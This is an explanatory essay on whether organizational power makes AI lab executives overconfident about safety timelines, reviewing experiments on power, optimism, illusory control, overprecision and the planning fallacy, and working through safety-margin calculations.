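# Does organizational power make AI lab leaders overconfident about safety timelines?

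## Power, overconfidence and safety timelines defined

Organizational power is the control that a person's position gives them over things other people want, such as pay, budgets, jobs or approval. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have argued that people with power become more optimistic, more certain of their judgements and more likely to believe they control things they do not. If they are right, this matters at AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, where a handful of executives decide when to train and release a new model. Their decisions rest partly on forecasts that nobody can yet check, such as how soon a model could help someone build a biological weapon and whether safeguards against that will be ready. An executive who is too hopeful or too sure about either forecast may release a model too early. Whether power makes such errors more likely is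 an empirical question, but "power", "overconfidence" and "timeline" each have several meanings, and evidence about one meaning does not always apply to another.

### Power and the sense of power

Most social psychologists define power as asymmetric control over valued resources, meaning that one person has power over another if she controls more of what he wants than he controls of what she wants. The resources can be material, like money, or social, like information and approval. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, find this too narrow and prefer to define power as having "the discretion and the means" to enforce one's will over others, which also includes charisma and expertise. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, defends the resource definition, arguing that a person without resources may persuade others but cannot make an unwilling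 person comply. The two definitions give different answers for a celebrated researcher with no budget, but both count the head of an AI lab as powerful, since he or she controls computing budgets, salaries and release dates. The resource definition is more practical because an outsider can check it against a company's rules.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision on deployment and accepts any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group appointed by the same leadership makes recommendations but cannot block a release, though the board may reverse a decision to release. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven co-founders, including the chief executive Dario Amodei and the president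 Daniela Amodei, hold 50.1% of the general stockholder vote through a single special share. An independent trust elects a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run the company indefinitely because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its head answers to the parent company.

The formal power described above can differ from a person's sense of power, which is how powerful they feel. Some people feel powerful in most situations whatever their job, and Tost cites research on people in positions of authority who feel powerless. A lab head with a secure majority of votes might still feel at the mercy of rivals, investors and chip suppliers.

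The difference between having power and feeling powerful matters because much of the laboratory evidence concerns the feeling. In power priming, experimenters make people feel powerful, usually by having them recall a time they had power over someone. Other experimenters give participants a small amount of real power. Guinote (2016), in *How Power Affects People*, describes a study in which participants assessed internship applicants after learning that their assessments would have either a 30% impact on the final decision or none. Guinote judges that these methods generally have similar effects. Tost is less sure, and points to an experiment in which giving people control and making them feel powerful led to different behaviour. Tost also argues that feeling powerful can make people feel responsible, and so more responsive to the views of others. This effect would work against overconfidence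 in a lab leader.

### Three forms of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) showed that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors, and illustrated the errors with a ten-question quiz.

- Overestimation is thinking one's own performance, ability, control or chance of success better than it is. A student believes he got five answers right when he got three.
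- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others. A student thinks her score the best in the class when half the class did better.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is right. A hundred students are each at least 90% sure of having scored below 5, and 20 of them turn out to have scored above 5.

One of these errors can increase while another decreases. Moore and Healy had 82 Carnegie Mellon students take 18 easy, medium and hard quizzes. The students put a probability on every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned more for more accurate probabilities. After hard quizzes they overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points on average, but placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. After easy quizzes they underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points and overplaced themselves by 0.48.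 Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. The ranges in which students had about 90% confidence contained the true score only 73% of the time, and 55% of the time when they had not yet seen the quiz.

Vanity plays no part in Moore and Healy's explanation of the flip. After a quiz, a person has a rough impression of how it went and averages it with what she expected beforehand:

estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression, with w between 0 and 1.

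Suppose she expected to score 5 and correctly senses that she scored 1. If w is 0.2, she will guess 1.8, which is too high. She knows less about other people, so her guess about them stays closer to 5. If w is 0.5 for them, she will guess 3. She therefore overestimates her own score but still thinks she did worse than everyone else.

Making a new kind of AI system safe is presumably hard, and harder than many people expect. Moore and Healy's theory therefore implies that anyone working on it would tend to overestimate their progress, whatever their power. A lab leader's overestimate of the company's progress on safety is not evidence about the effect of power unless it is compared with the estimates of less powerful people judging the same problem. Moore and Healy concede that their theory does little to explain when overprecision arises, which leaves more room for power as a cause of it.

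Optimism is the expectation of better outcomes or lower risks than the evidence warrants. It overlaps with overestimation but can be about something other than oneself, as when an executive is too hopeful about a competitor's restraint. Optimism and overprecision can also occur separately. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe on thin evidence is overprecise but not optimistic. People can even be pessimistic in general but optimistic about themselves. Moore and Healy cite findings that people overestimate their risk of dying in the coming year while believing they are at less risk than their peers. A lab leader could similarly rate the danger from AI as high but the danger from their own company as comparatively low.

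The illusion of control is the false belief that one can influence an outcome. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) introduced the idea and measured it as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds. Langer added features of skilled activity to games of chance and predicted that they would make people inappropriately confident. Some participants cut cards against a nervous opponent and others against a confident one; some lottery players chose their ticket and others did not. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, cites four replication experiments from 1995 to suggest that the effect may be more fragile than the 1975 paper implied.

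Moore and Healy treat the illusion of control as a kind of overestimation. They report that people overestimate their control mainly when they have little, and tend to underestimate it when they have a lot. A chief executive controls staffing and release dates, but anyone has much less control over how quickly a research problem is solved, so an illusion of control would more plausibly show up there.

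### Safety timelines and the safety margin

A safety timeline is a forecast of when a dangerous capability will arrive, when adequate safeguards against it will be ready, or how long testing needs to take before release. The safety margin is the capability date minus the safeguards date. If the capability arrives in January 2029 and the safeguards are ready in April 2029, the margin is minus three months.

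How much a negative margin matters depends on the capability. OpenAI distinguishes "High" capability, which significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which opens up a new kind of threat. Its rules require sufficient safeguards before deployment for a High-capability model, and even during development for a Critical one. A lab can therefore deal with a negative margin on a High-capability model by delaying release until the safeguards are ready, but delaying release is not enough for a Critical one.

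A leader can be overconfident about capability, safeguards or both, and each case affects the margin differently. For example, the dates above could turn out to be correct while a forecaster expects one or both events six months too early.

| Forecast | Capability arrives | Safeguards ready | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What really happens | January 2029 | April 2029 | −3 months |
| Capability too soon | July 2028 | April 2029 | −9 months |
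| Safeguards too soon | January 2029 | October 2028 | +3 months |
| Both too soon | July 2028 | October 2028 | −3 months |

Someone who expects capabilities too soon may be overconfident about the company's engineering, but the forecast makes the safety problem look worse than it is. Predicting fast progress is therefore part of an optimistic view of safety only if the forecaster also expects safeguards to keep up. The forecaster can get both dates wrong and still be right about the time between them. Being wrongly sure that a dangerous capability is far off makes that time look longer than it is, as does expecting safeguards too soon.

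Overprecision can make a leader underestimate risk even when the best guesses are sound. Suppose the expected margin is plus six months and the errors in the two dates are independent and normally distributed. If each date has a standard deviation of three months, the chance that the safeguards come late is about 8%. If the true standard deviation is nine months, the chance is about 32%, so a leader who assumes three months understates the risk by a factor of about four.

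Whether a capability has arrived is partly a matter of judgement. In its record of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) stated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In 2024 it had admitted that its methods could not confidently predict the safety buffer its earlier policy called for, which was meant to cover growth in the scale of its models. In these published statements, at least, Anthropic showed the opposite of overprecision.

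Estimates of testing time are open to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even when similar tasks ran late. Anthropic's 2024 review describes a mild case, in which one round of evaluations ran three days past its three-month deadline. The company lengthened the interval to six months because it concluded that the shorter one encouraged rushed, poorer tests.

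### From power to a decision

The hypothesis is a causal chain in which one step can hold without the next. Power changes a leader's judgement, this biases a forecast or risk estimate, and the biased estimate leads to a decision the leader would not otherwise have made.

Sturm and Antonakis insist that to show that power changes judgement, researchers have to separate the effect of having power from the traits of people who seek it. *Individual Differences in Overconfidence* reports substantial evidence for a "core overconfidence" that is stable in individuals over both short and long periods. Chief executives may therefore be overconfident because companies promote overconfident people, rather than because power made them so. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by assigning power at random, but their results may then reflect demand effects, which arise when participants guess what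 the experimenter expects. For example, a person who has just written a page about being in charge may guess that the next questions test boldness. Sturm and Antonakis think much of the experimental work on power's harmful effects has this flaw, and they ask for studies with real power and real stakes.

Testing whether power makes leaders' forecasts overconfident requires different evidence from testing its effect on judgement. A student who feels powerful for ten minutes is in a very different position from a chief executive with a research staff. The staff's data may correct the executive's hunches or merely supply reasons for them. The best evidence would be dated forecasts with clear outcomes, compared with forecasts from people who had the same information and less power. A single missed date shows little. Detecting overprecision in particular requires many forecasts with stated probabilities.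 If a leader is well calibrated, about eighteen of every twenty events they call 90% likely should happen. Public statements are also hard to interpret, because an executive may name an early date to attract investors or staff without quite believing it.

The last step is to show that a more accurate forecast would have changed the decision. Useful evidence would include internal risk estimates, the safety staff's advice and the leader's stated reasons for departing from it. OpenAI's procedure, in which the safety group recommends and the leadership decides, ought to leave such a record whenever the two disagree. But a disagreement would not by itself show overconfidence. The leadership might have been responding to pressure from competitors, and the rules expressly allow it to accept residual risk. An executive who judges a risk accurately and accepts it is not overconfident, even if the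 decision is reckless.

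## How power raises optimism, the sense of control and certainty

The claim that power changes a person's judgement rests largely on a theory from 2003 and on fourteen experiments in three later papers. Five of the experiments are about optimism about risk, four are about the illusion of control, and five are about certainty in one's own knowledge. A small group of psychologists did most of this work. Adam Galinsky co-wrote all three experimental papers, and Cameron Anderson and Deborah Gruenfeld, two of the three psychologists who proposed the theory, each co-wrote one.

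### The approach-inhibition theory

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, attributed the effects of power to two motivational systems. The approach system moves people towards things they want. The inhibition system makes them hold back and avoid things that could hurt them. According to the theory, power activates the approach system because it brings rewards and the freedom to act. People without power face more threats, punishment and social constraint, which activate the inhibition system.

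The theory consists of twelve propositions, most of them in pairs. It predicts that powerful people feel more positive emotion, notice rewards more, think more automatically and act with less restraint, while powerless people feel more negative emotion, pay more attention to threats, think more deliberately and hold back. For example, if a manager and an assistant read the same plan for a new product, the manager should be quicker to notice the sales it might bring, and the assistant quicker to notice what could go wrong.

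Attention to rewards is a fairly direct reason to expect powerful people to be optimistic, because someone who mostly notices rewards will find good outcomes easier to imagine. Automatic thinking is a weaker reason to expect certainty. It leaves less time for second thoughts, but a quick judgement can still be tentative. Powerless people don't necessarily judge better, because someone who is always watching for threats may see more of them than there are.

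Keltner and colleagues define power as the capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. They distinguish it from status, which is the respect others give a person, and from authority, which comes with an institutional role. They also expect power's effects to depend on circumstances, including how stable the power is, whether it is under threat and whether the person is accountable to others. The theory therefore fits an executive with a secure majority of votes better than one who expects the board to dismiss her next month.

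Other psychologists had argued the opposite, that powerful people might act more cautiously because they have more to lose, while people with little power might gamble because they have little to lose.

### Lower estimates of danger

Anderson and Galinsky tested the two views in five studies with students, reported in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006). Anderson's business school at the University of California, Berkeley, summarised the studies in a release on Newswise.

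The simplest study measured how powerful the students felt in general and asked how likely various events were to happen to them. Students who felt more powerful were more optimistic about enjoying their first job after graduation, avoiding gum disease and avoiding turbulence on a flight, which no passenger can influence. *Power, Optimism and Risk-taking in the case of Mongolia* (Khishignyam, Bumdari and Badamdash, 2022) used an adapted version of this test, in which participants rated sixteen events from −4 (very unlikely) to +4 (very likely). Its results contrasted strongly with the American ones.

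Anderson and Galinsky only measured the sense of power in this study, so feeling powerful may make people optimistic, or optimistic people may feel more powerful. To avoid this problem in their next study, they put some students in a high-power frame of mind and others in a low-power one. The students then estimated dangers in the world at large, such as floods, fires and heart disease, and the high-power students gave more optimistic estimates. In the Mongolian version of this measure, participants estimated how many people die each year from each of seventeen causes.

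The students in this study were judging dangers to people in general, so they were not simply flattering themselves. The difference between the two groups is evidence that feeling powerful changes judgement, but finding out which group was more accurate would require comparing both groups' estimates with the actual death rates.

The other three studies dealt with risk-taking. In one of them, Anderson and Galinsky primed students with the idea of power without the students noticing. Khishignyam and colleagues did this by having people build sentences out of sets of words, some of which included terms like "authority" and "supervision". The American students then had to decide what a large car manufacturer should do about plant closures and layoffs. The Mongolian version, about a construction company with three projects and 6,000 jobs at stake, shows how such a choice works:

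- Plan A saves one project and 2,000 jobs for certain.
- Plan B has a one-third chance of saving all three projects and all 6,000 jobs, and a two-thirds chance of saving nothing.

Both plans save 2,000 jobs on average, but B is riskier. Some participants read the same plans described as losses, with A losing 4,000 jobs. In the American study, students primed with high power were more likely to choose the riskier plan than students in the neutral or low-power groups. The wording also affected choices, independently of power.

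This result is harder to interpret as optimism. When a problem gives the odds, a participant cannot be too hopeful about them without ignoring the stated numbers. Perhaps powerful students felt that a one-third chance was better than it sounds, or minded the risk less. In either case, choosing a gamble that is equally good on average is not a mistake.

In their last two studies, Anderson and Galinsky examined the reasons for risk-taking. They first gave students a story about a sexual encounter with no condom available and asked how likely they would be to go ahead. Students who felt powerful saw less danger and were more willing. In the final study, pairs of students negotiated as recruiter and job candidate. The more powerful students felt, the more they revealed about what they wanted from the deal, which is risky because the other side can exploit the information.

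In both cases Anderson and Galinsky concluded that powerful participants took more risks because they viewed the risks more optimistically. *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* (2022) notes that this optimism explained only part of the effect in the negotiation. Anderson and Galinsky also tested self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do what a situation requires, and found that it did not explain the extra risk-taking.

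That distinction matters because a better estimate of the danger could change the decisions of executives who underestimate the risks they take, but might make little difference to those who believe they can handle anything.

Optimism about risk can also help in a negotiation. Anderson pointed out that negotiators often have to share information to find a deal that suits both sides, so a person who feels weak and keeps quiet can end up worse off. But someone with a large advantage may reveal too much. Whether feeling powerful helps depends on whether the person was too cautious to begin with.

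Finally, the effects were weaker when the powerful person felt responsible. This agrees with Tost's argument that feeling powerful can make people more responsive to others. For an executive, the result may depend on whom they feel responsible to. An executive who worries mainly about the people a product could harm might become more careful, while one who worries mainly about shareholders might become more careful about losing market share.

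### Control over chance events

In *Illusory Control*, Nathanael Fast, Gruenfeld, Niro Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) report four experiments on people's belief that they can do something about a danger, which is different from seeing less danger.

They began with a variation on Langer's work on games of chance. As Rigoglioso (2008) describes it, participants first wrote about a time when they had or lacked power over other people, while a baseline group did neither. The experimenters then offered participants a reward for correctly predicting a die roll and let them choose whether to roll the die themselves or have someone else roll it. The chance of a correct prediction is one in six whoever rolls, so the researchers took choosing to roll as a sign that the participant felt some control over the result.

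All 13 participants in the high-power group, who remembered having power, chose to roll, compared with 69% of the baseline group and 58% of the low-power group. The high-power group was 31 percentage points above the baseline and the low-power group was 11 points below it. Though the sample was small, this suggests that feeling powerful had a larger effect than feeling powerless.

The measure's weakness is that rolling the die is free. Participants might know that the odds are the same and still roll because it is more fun, or because remembering a time in charge puts them in the mood to do things themselves. A more demanding test would charge a small fee for rolling. If participants paid it in order to win, that would be strong evidence that they believed they could control the result.

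In the second experiment, Fast's team used roles instead of memories. They told 30 students that they would take part in a role play, some as managers and some as workers. Before it began, the students did what they thought was an unrelated task. They read about an organisation and rated how much control they would have over it if they worked there, and how optimistic they were about its future. The average rating for control was 5.33 among managers and 2.53 among workers. The average for optimism was 4.72 among managers and 4.02 among workers.

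The organisation had no connection with the role play, so being a manager in one gave a student no influence over the other. Fast took the result as evidence that people in a position of power believe they control things that position doesn't let them influence. However, students who had just learned that they would be managers may have imagined joining the new organisation as managers too. A higher rating would then be reasonable, because managers do have more control than workers. This objection is weaker against the die experiment, where no job title could affect how the die landed.

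Fast's team also wanted to know why the managers were more optimistic, and used a mediation test to find out. Such a test divides the total effect of one thing on another into a part that passes through a third thing and a part that does not:

total effect = direct effect + a × b

Being a manager raised perceived control by 2.80 points, so *a* is 2.80. *b* is how much optimism rises with each extra point of perceived control among people in the same role. The total effect of being a manager on optimism was 0.70 points. If perceived control accounted for all of it, the direct effect would be zero and *b* would be 0.25, since 2.80 × 0.25 = 0.70.

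The paper concludes that power raises optimism by raising perceived control. Assigning students to roles supports the claim that being a manager caused the higher control ratings. It doesn't similarly support the claim that perceived control raised optimism, because students weren't assigned a level of perceived control. Students who were hopeful about the organisation for some other reason might have rated their own influence higher as a result, and a mediation test would produce much the same numbers in that case.

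In a later experiment, participants again wrote about having or lacking power, then answered questions about their self-esteem, whether they would vote in the next election, how much their vote would affect the result and how much influence they had over the national economy. Those who remembered having power reported much higher self-esteem, thought they had more influence and were more likely to say they would vote.

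Mood could also explain these results. According to Keltner and colleagues, power makes people feel good, and happy people might be hopeful about everything. Fast's team therefore measured happiness in the fourth experiment, and Rigoglioso reports that it was similar in the two groups. If power does not change happiness, *a* in the formula is zero, and happiness cannot explain any of the effect. The result counts against mood as the explanation, but it also fits poorly with the approach-inhibition theory, which predicts that powerful people should have been happier.

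The illusion of control can help powerful people achieve what looks impossible, the researchers note in *Power and the Illusion of Control*, the Association for Psychological Science's release about the experiments. Fast similarly told Rigoglioso that powerful people shape the world partly because they believe they can, and so they try. An executive who overestimates the chance of solving a hard research problem may fund work that a more realistic colleague would have abandoned. The belief becomes dangerous when it replaces a precaution, for example if the executive skips a backup plan because they are sure the research will succeed.

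### Certainty about one's own knowledge

In *Power and overconfident decision-making*, Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues (2012) studied how confident powerful people are in what they know. They ran five experiments in which overconfidence could cost participants money.

*Does power cloud one's ability to make good decisions?* (2012), a release from the University of Southern California, describes the basic procedure. Participants wrote about having or lacking power over others, answered six factual questions and set a "confidence boundary" on how well they had done. They then bet money on the accuracy of their knowledge. Those who had been thinking about their own power lost money, while the others bet more cautiously and did not.

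The bets are more convincing than a rating scale because money gave participants a reason to be honest with themselves. They also give the researchers a standard of accuracy that the studies of danger and control mostly lacked. If one group loses money on its bets and the other does not, the losing group was too confident, not just more confident than the other.

Fast calls the error overprecision, which he defines as the tendency "to overestimate the accuracy of personal knowledge". That is slightly broader than Moore and Healy's definition. A participant who bets that she got five questions right when she got three loses whether she overestimated her score or was too sure of a sensible best guess. The losses are good evidence of overconfidence, but not always of which kind.

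The researchers used the memory task in the first three experiments. In the third, they also measured mood and the sense of power, and found that the sense of power explained the overconfidence but mood did not. This is the second paper in which mood did not explain the effect of power.

The fourth experiment used people's power at work instead of a memory. Those with more power were more overconfident, but only when their access to power was on their minds.

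In the fifth experiment, the researchers assigned participants to high-power or low-power roles and gave them yes-or-no questions that supposedly measured leadership aptitude. A computer then gave each person a random, false score from "poor" to "excellent" and told those with low scores that they "may not be as competent as others". Everyone then bet on how well they would answer six trivia questions. Powerful participants again lost more money, except those whose false score had made them doubt their competence.

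This is stronger evidence about the cause than a mediation test, because the researchers induced the doubt in randomly chosen participants. Fast and colleagues concluded that power leads to overconfident decisions only when it makes people feel powerful. But bad news about one's abilities may make anyone bet less, whether or not it changes how powerful they feel. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to lower people's sense of power without questioning their competence, for example by telling them that someone else will make the final decision.

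Overconfidence may also hurt performance, since a person who is sure of an answer has less reason to check it. Fast and colleagues reported that overconfident power holders did worse on tasks that reward accuracy.

In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) extended the question from facts to understanding. They studied the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they understand how things work better than they do. Someone may feel sure they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it. In the first study, 163 people, nearly all students, imagined either choosing a flatmate for a large apartment or urgently needing a room in an unattractive one. They rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices, such as a sewing machine, or procedures, such as cooking pasta. Then they wrote explanations and rated their understanding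 again. Five trained students also rated the explanations.

| Group | Own rating before explaining | Judges' rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, high power | 2.61 | 2.14 | 0.47 |
| Devices, low power | 2.53 | 2.53 | 0.00 |
| Procedures, high power | 4.43 | 3.88 | 0.55 |
| Procedures, low power | 4.24 | 4.20 | 0.04 |

Compared with the marks judges gave their explanations, participants who imagined having power overrated their understanding by about half a point, while the others hardly overrated theirs. Most of this difference arose because the judges gave the powerful group's explanations lower marks, as that group's own ratings were only slightly higher than the other group's. Feeling powerful may have done more to make people explain things less carefully than to make them feel better informed. Körner and colleagues had not preregistered the comparison with the judges' marks,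 meaning they had not committed to it before collecting the data.

Researchers more often measure the illusion by how far people lower their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain how something works. In the first study, ratings for devices fell by 0.51 points in the high-power group and 0.20 in the low-power group. In the second study, 202 people imagined either leading a student consultancy and choosing whom to interview, or applying to it for a job they badly needed. The assigned role had a very large effect on how powerful they felt, but no detectable effect on the illusion. Körner and colleagues concluded from their three studies that power had only a small impact on the illusion. Power may therefore affect people's general confidence more than their belief that they understand a complicated mechanism.

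### Predictions for an executive judging an AI risk

Suppose a chief executive has to decide whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A safety researcher at the company has read the same test results but has no say in the decision. If the findings from experiments on power carry over to AI labs, the executive should be more optimistic and more certain than the researcher, and feel more in control.

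The approach-inhibition theory implies that, if asked to write down what matters about the release, the executive would think first of the scientists and customers the model could help, while the researcher would think first of how someone could misuse it. This difference should shrink if the executive's position is insecure or if she has to justify the decision to others. But a threat would not necessarily make her more careful about weapons. If she fears that a competitor is about to overtake the company, she could try to prevent that by releasing the model sooner.

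Anderson and Galinsky's studies imply that the executive would give a lower probability of serious harm than the researcher, perhaps 2% rather than 4%. Since they found that powerful people took more risk largely because they saw less of it, much of the disagreement about whether to release should disappear once the two agree on the probability. Some might remain, because students in the layoff study preferred the gamble even when they knew the odds. An executive who felt personally responsible for the outcome should be less optimistic. The negotiation study also implies that an executive who feels powerful might tell regulators or rival labs more about the company's safety problems than one who feels weak, because she sees less danger in doing so.

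The work on illusory control implies that the executive and the researcher would disagree more about some risks than others. The company decides who gets access to the model and how closely to monitor them, but it has much less influence over how clever an attacker will be or whether a competitor will show restraint. The executive should be more optimistic than the researcher about these outside factors in particular, and more inclined to think that her company can still affect them. She may also prefer that her own company build a dangerous model than leave it to someone else, much as the participants preferred to roll the die themselves. Their preference made no sense because the odds were the same whoever rolled. AI companies can differ in how careful they are, so the executive's preference suggests an illusion only if she cannot name anything her company would do better.

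The betting experiments concern how much doubt the executive would admit. The researcher might put the probability of serious harm between 1% and 10%, and the executive between 2% and 3%. Her range should be narrowest when her power is on her mind, such as just after a meeting in which everyone deferred to her. It should be wider if she has recently had reason to doubt her own competence, perhaps because safeguards she had vouched for proved easy to get around. Her range could therefore change from week to week without any new evidence about the model.

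She might also be more confident than the researcher that she knows why the safeguards work. Körner's results suggest that this difference would be small, and that the quality of her explanation when someone asks for one would be a better sign of trouble.

These predictions can conflict. An executive who says that AI is extremely dangerous but that her own company's models will be safe fits the idea of illusory control quite well. She fits Anderson and Galinsky's findings less well, because students who felt powerful saw less danger both to themselves and in the world at large.

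## How power shortens estimates of the time needed

To forecast when safeguards will be ready, lab leaders have to estimate how long the work will take. The experiments on danger, control and certainty did not measure such estimates, but *How Long Will It Take?* (Weick and Guinote, 2010) reports four studies in which students made them. In all four, students with more power gave shorter forecasts. In the three studies that also recorded when the work was finished, their forecasts were less accurate than those of students with less power. The students with less power usually underestimated too, because almost everyone is prone to the planning fallacy.

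### What planners leave out

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, attributed the planning fallacy to the information planners use. Someone planning a building knows details such as its design and suppliers. They may also know how long similar buildings took, but they tend to ignore this and imagine the steps of their own plan instead. Kahneman and Tversky say scientists and writers are notoriously prone to the error, even after long experience of missing their own schedules. People often make it even when underestimating harms them, so wishful thinking cannot be the whole explanation.

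Planners also fail to see how small risks add up. Suppose ten independent events, such as a strike or a late delivery, could each delay the building, and each has a 5% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one delay is about 40%. Adding spare time to the plan rarely helps enough, because people stay too close to their original estimate.

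In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who submitted before the researchers stopped keeping records had expected to need 33.9 days on average, but took 55.5. Fewer than half of the students met even the date they had given assuming everything went as badly as possible. In another of the paper's studies, students were on average 74% sure that they would finish an academic project by the date they named, but only 37% did.

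Planners leave out how long similar tasks took, what could go wrong, and the smaller tasks that make up the job. Buehler's team found evidence of the first two omissions by having students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% were about past problems. Weick and Guinote cite experiments by Kruger and Evans in which people underestimated the time needed by less after breaking a task into smaller ones.

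Remembering the past is not enough to correct overly optimistic forecasts. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students who forecast unprompted finished 1.3 days later than they expected. Those who first recalled when they usually finished such assignments still finished 1.0 day late. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and described how that could happen. Their forecasts missed by only 0.1 days on average, because those that were too late cancelled out those that were too early. Individually, their forecasts were no more accurate than those of the other groups.

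### Four studies of power and time

Weick and Guinote expected power to make these omissions worse. Earlier research by Guinote suggested that powerful people focus on their goal and pay less attention to anything else. This can help them get work done, but it should make their forecasts less accurate, because forecasting depends on remembering past delays and noticing obstacles.

In the first study, the researchers told 20 students that their university might require all future students to take part in psychology projects. Half learned that their opinions would count for 50% of the decision, and the rest that their opinions would not affect it. In what seemed to be an unrelated task, the students then forecast when they would finish a first draft of their next coursework assignment, finish the final version and hand it in. The researchers telephoned two weeks later to find out when the students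 had done each of these.

In the second study, which used power priming, forty students wrote about either having power over someone or someone having power over them. Each student then estimated how long it would take to format a short text to match a template, and formatted it while the experimenter secretly timed them. Weick and Guinote excluded two students with extreme results.

| Task and group | Forecast | Actual | Average error |
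|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, power | 4.93 days before deadline | 2.47 days before | 2.46 days |
| Coursework, control | 2.70 days before deadline | 1.30 days before | 1.40 days |
| Formatting, power | 3.95 minutes | 8.91 minutes | 4.96 minutes |
| Formatting, powerless | 6.32 minutes | 9.13 minutes | 2.81 minutes |

In both studies, the powerful group's error was more than 75% larger than the comparison group's. In the coursework study, the powerful students also finished earlier, so power seems to have made them more productive as well as less accurate. Each group ended up with about half the spare time it had expected. Weick and Guinote counted days before the deadline rather than days of work, so the result does not show by what fraction each group underestimated the time needed. Each group also had only ten students, and their assignments differed, so the powerful students may have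 had harder ones.

The formatting task is better evidence because everyone did the same work. The two groups took about the same time and made similar numbers of mistakes, but the powerful group forecast 44% of the time it needed and the powerless group 69%. The experiment had no neutral group, so the gap could come from remembering power shortening the forecasts, remembering powerlessness lengthening them, or both.

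In the third study, 64 students wrote about having or lacking power and then estimated how long four familiar activities would take them: writing a 2,000-word essay, getting ready for an evening out, shopping at a supermarket and cooking a three-course meal. Half of each group first recalled how long the activities had taken them before and described how they would do them given that experience. Without this reminder, the estimates of students who had written about having power were 0.31 standard deviations below the overall average, and those of students who had written about lacking it were 0.14 above. With the reminder, the first group's estimates rose to 0.14 above the average, while the second group's hardly changed.

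Nobody actually wrote the essay or cooked the meal, so this study shows which estimates were shorter but cannot show which were more accurate.

The last study was a survey of students across the university. They rated their sense of power in everyday relationships by judging statements such as "I can get others to do what I want". They then forecast when they would start reading for an assignment, start writing, finish writing and submit. Of the 421 students who answered, 249 replied again after the deadline, and Weick and Guinote could use the answers of 206. Students who felt more powerful expected to finish earlier (a correlation of 0.20) but did not (−0.03), so their errors were larger (0.21). Differences in the sense of power account for only about 4% of the variation in error.

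### Narrow attention as the explanation

Weick and Guinote concluded that power shortens forecasts by narrowing attention, and found no sign that optimism, mood or self-efficacy was responsible. Anderson and Galinsky had found that optimism explained at least part of the extra risk-taking by people with power. If Weick and Guinote are right, power affects forecasts of time differently from estimates of danger. A lab leader who is gloomy about AI in general could then still give dates that are too early, because he or she is not thinking about past delays.

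The evidence that attention explains the effect comes mainly from the study of everyday activities. If powerful people forecast badly because they overlook the past, a reminder of the past should help them and do little for people who were already thinking about it. The study found this pattern, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.050). If the reminder had affected both groups equally, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twenty.

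The evidence against optimism as the explanation is also weaker than it first appears. Weick and Guinote measured optimism only in the survey, with a questionnaire about people's general outlook. This might miss a student who expects little from life but is sure that a particular essay will go well. They measured self-efficacy and mood in two studies each. When they analyzed optimism, self-efficacy, mood and the sense of power together in the survey, only the sense of power still predicted the size of the error.

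*The Planning Fallacy put into Context* (Morrissey, 2019) fits this account less easily. Participants gave shorter forecasts after a task they could control than after one they could not, but their forecasts were unrelated to how much control they felt they had. In Weick and Guinote's survey, however, feeling powerful did predict shorter forecasts. Both results could be right, because controlling a task is different from having power over people. If Morrissey's result extends to executives, a leader who spends the day giving instructions that others carry out might give too short a forecast even while feeling powerless against competitors.

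### What shorter estimates do to the safety margin

Expecting both dates six months too soon leaves the safety margin unchanged, but a planner may instead leave out a fraction of the time, which is a larger error for longer work. Let *C* be the number of years until a dangerous capability will really arrive, and *S* the number until adequate safeguards will really be ready. The true safety margin is *C* − *S*. If a leader underestimates the first number by a fraction *c* and the second by a fraction *s*, then:

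forecast margin = (1 − *c*)*C* − (1 − *s*)*S*

Suppose the capability needs 4 years and the safeguards need 6, so the true margin is −2 years. If the leader underestimates both by 25%, the forecasts are 3 years and 4.5 years, and the margin is −1.5 years. The leader correctly expects the safeguards to come late, but plans for a delay that is six months too short. In general, when *c* and *s* are equal, the forecast margin is (1 − *c*)(*C* − *S*), which has the same sign as the true margin but is closer to zero.

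The forecast margin turns positive only if (1 − *s*)*S* is less than (1 − *c*)*C*, which means that:

*s* > 1 − (1 − *c*)*C*/*S*

If the leader underestimates the time needed for the capability by 10%, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.9 × 4/6, or 0.4. The leader would then have to underestimate the time needed for the safeguards by more than 40% to believe that the safeguards will be ready first.

| Forecast for the capability (true figure: 4 years) | Underestimate of safeguards that makes the margin positive |
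|---|---|
| 5 years (25% too long) | More than 17% |
| 4 years (correct) | More than 33% |
| 3.6 years (10% too short) | More than 40% |
| 3 years (25% too short) | More than 50% |
| 2 years (50% too short) | More than 67% |

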